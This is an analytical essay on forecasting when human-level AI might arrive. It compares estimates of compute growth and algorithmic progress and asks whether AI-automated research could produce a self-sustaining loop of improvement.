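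Alexander estimates that Cotra's forecast had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI systems speed up AI research, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. Alexander says that Davidson assumed similarly slow progress in algorithms, and that Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox reran it with Epoch AI's figures. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this doesn't show that the forecast is right. The rerun corrects the growth rate, but how much compute is required remains as uncertain as before.

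Cotra's decision to build the forecast around compute also relied on a division of credit. One reason Epoch AI lists for the decision is that compute had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown only 44-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then account for 14% of the progress. But the 44-fold figure covers only seven years and only AlexNet's level of accuracy. If the compute requirement had halved every nine months from 2010 to 2022, it would have fallen by a factor of about 65,000, and algorithms would account for about a third of the progress.

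Some early readers noticed weaknesses in how Cotra's model handled algorithmic progress. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model depended mainly on Moore's law continuing, and mentioned in passing that its algorithmic forecast came from one paper on ImageNet classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, objected that the model treated algorithmic efficiency as a single value instead of a range, which made its conclusions too confident.

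### Closing a million-fold gap

Suppose that human-level AI needs a million times as much effective compute as the largest current training runs. If training compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and algorithms halve the compute requirement every $h$ months, the gap closes after

$$T = \frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln g + \frac{12}{h}\ln 2} \text{ years.}$$

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. The table uses 4.5-fold growth a year and compares it with Moore's law, a doubling every two years. The table's halving times are the two main estimates from image recognition.

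| Growth of training compute | No algorithmic progress | Halving every 16 months | Halving every 9 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5-fold a year | 9.2 years | 6.8 years | 5.7 years |
| Moore's law | 40 years | 16 years | 11 years |
| None | never | 27 years | 15 years |

The choice between the two halving times moves the forecast date by only about a year if compute grows quickly, by five years under Moore's law, and by nearly twelve if compute stops growing. Ignoring algorithmic progress makes the date 3.5 years later if compute grows quickly and 29 years later under Moore's law.

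Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year is hard to sustain. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, spending has to more than triple every year to keep up that growth, unless developers train for longer or use their chips better. After 5.7 years, the largest run would cost about a thousand times as much. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the growth of the whole economy as possible limits.

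The division of credit can change a forecast a great deal even when forecasters agree on total growth. Suppose effective compute has been growing 10.7-fold a year. If physical compute and algorithms both stay on trend, all the forecasters will expect the gap to close in 5.8 years. If growth in physical compute slows to the pace of Moore's law, those who credit algorithms with a fifth of past growth will expect it to take 17 years, those who credit them with half will expect nine, and those who credit them with four fifths will expect six.

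Some recent forecasts don't at first depend on how credit is divided, because they extrapolate results directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guesses that AI could begin seriously improving itself once its time horizon is between a few weeks and a few months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 tests into one scale, on which the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend gives a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

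Forecasters need to divide the credit as soon as one input changes. The same researchers estimate that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed fixed. By their formula for converting units into time horizons, three years of that slower growth would give a horizon of about one week instead of 17. Their range for the fixed-compute estimate is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so compute growth could account for almost all of the trend or very little of it.

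### When algorithms need growing compute

The formula for the million-fold gap treats algorithms and compute as independent, so a slowdown in one does not affect the other. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest otherwise, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. If much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from running existing methods at larger scales, that progress will slow when growth in compute does.

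Algorithmic efficiency might have no trend of its own and instead grow in proportion to $T^{0.61}$, where $T$ is training compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, this would look the same as an independent trend that halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months. The table compares this case with fully independent progress and with a mixture in which 88% of the gain depends on scale, the share Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

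| Growth of training compute | Independent of scale | 88% dependent on scale | Fully dependent on scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5-fold a year | 5.7 years | 5.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Moore's law | 11 years | 21 years | 25 years |
| None | 15 years | 125 years | never |

The first row is the same under every assumption, so a forecaster can't tell which assumption is right by watching the trend while compute keeps growing fast. The other rows are only as reliable as the 88% figure, which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from very small training runs and measured against LSTMs.

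Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is compute. If compute stays at $T = 10$, improving the algorithms from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but further improvement adds nothing until compute grows. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute budgets were growing. Researchers with fixed compute would have no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them, so they would try to get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, the past record exaggerates how much a lack of compute slows progress.

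### Recent estimates of the rate

For language models, most recent estimates show faster algorithmic progress than the vision figures, but they disagree widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the gain was threefold a year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, gives about sixfold. Its estimates range from no gain to 50-fold, depending on which family of models the researchers used to estimate how much compute helps. For the models with the best algorithms for their time, rather than the most capable ones, the estimate is ninefold.

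The fastest estimates of algorithmic progress come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute needed to reach each level of capability fell. The median rate across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by judgement was 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

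These are rates for catching up with a level that others have already reached. A developer can do that with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In a review for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. But distillation doesn't help a developer who already has the largest model reach a higher level with the same compute. The catch-up rate is therefore more useful for predicting when smaller laboratories will copy a system than when someone will first build it.

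Ho's best guess, covering all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He describes the evidence as shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. Estimates that follow individual models have very few data points and can give extreme results. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a gain of more than 200-million-fold a year. Ho also finds it hard to reconcile his figure with how little model designs seem to have changed. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference but isn't sure they are enough to account for it.

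The table converts the estimates into the time needed to close the million-fold gap, treating progress as independent of compute.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Compute grows at Moore's law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core learning methods only | 1.3× | not given | 7.8 years | 23 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest budgets | 2.5× | not given | 5.7 years | 11 years |
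| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5 to 64 | 5.3 years | 9.6 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1 to 50 | 4.2 years | 6.5 years |
| Anson Ho (2026) | 10× | 2 to 50 | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16× | not given | 3.2 years | 4.4 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | not given | 2.5 years | 3.1 years |

The lowest estimate is the same 30% a year that Cotra assumed, but it leaves out the switch to the transformer, the Chinchilla rule and all improvements in data. Its author also warns of double counting in the higher figures. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slow links between them cut the usable share of their rated speed from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outside observer who estimates compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% has already counted that gain. Multiplying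 the two figures therefore overstates the growth in effective compute.

The newest estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 list is Ho's, from February. They say newer estimates are difficult because nobody outside the companies knows the training compute of recent models well.

### Whether automated research could replace more compute

If compute stopped growing and Ho's rate of tenfold a year continued, the million-fold gap would close in six years. If 88% of that progress depended on growing compute, closing it would take 50 years. Some forecasters think AI systems that do AI research could make up for the slower progress, because better systems would find better algorithms, which would improve the systems further.

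Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition under which this loop speeds up by itself, with no growth in compute or human researchers. In simplified notation it is

$$r \cdot u \cdot s > 1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when progress is steady. The factor $u$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and $s$ is the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. They estimate $s$ at 6.5, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase in effective compute. They set $r$ to 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The loop then sustains itself only if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%.

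Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers had meanwhile reported in a survey that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point. The researchers think even this is too high, partly because the survey figure is probably exaggerated and partly because labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

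That conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. With Ho's estimate of tenfold a year instead of threefold, $r$ rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they calculated. Across Ho's range, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, the threshold falls from 24% to 4%. However, the faster rate may not belong in this formula, because it includes gains from data and later stages of training. Research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which lowers $r$. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

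According to Ho, earlier analyses of a self-accelerating loop used the threefold estimate, and correcting it makes such a loop look more likely. But those analyses also left out training compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so he thinks they probably gave researchers too much credit. Overall, he became less convinced that the loop would take off. He thinks that if many large gains were available at fixed compute, people would probably have found them already, though a very large number of capable AI researchers might still succeed where people haven't.

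Better data is probably the strongest reason to expect progress without more compute. Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. AI systems could help build reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored practice tasks that developers now use in training. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point and add that filtering pretraining text probably gives a one-time gain, while developers can keep producing new practice tasks.

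Research also needs compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. It is unclear how far extra researchers could make up for fewer experiments, and published estimates range from the two being good substitutes to near-perfect complements. As a cheap way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

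There is also some direct evidence of how well AI systems do research. In a comparison by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. However, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that returns fell quickly when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on a small model, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

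Adding a very large number of AI researchers might not speed up progress proportionally. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that progress could depend on how well people or machines can divide research into pieces and combine the results. Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint, but still gives a 15% chance to an extreme speed-up in which algorithms and data improve by five orders of magnitude within a year.
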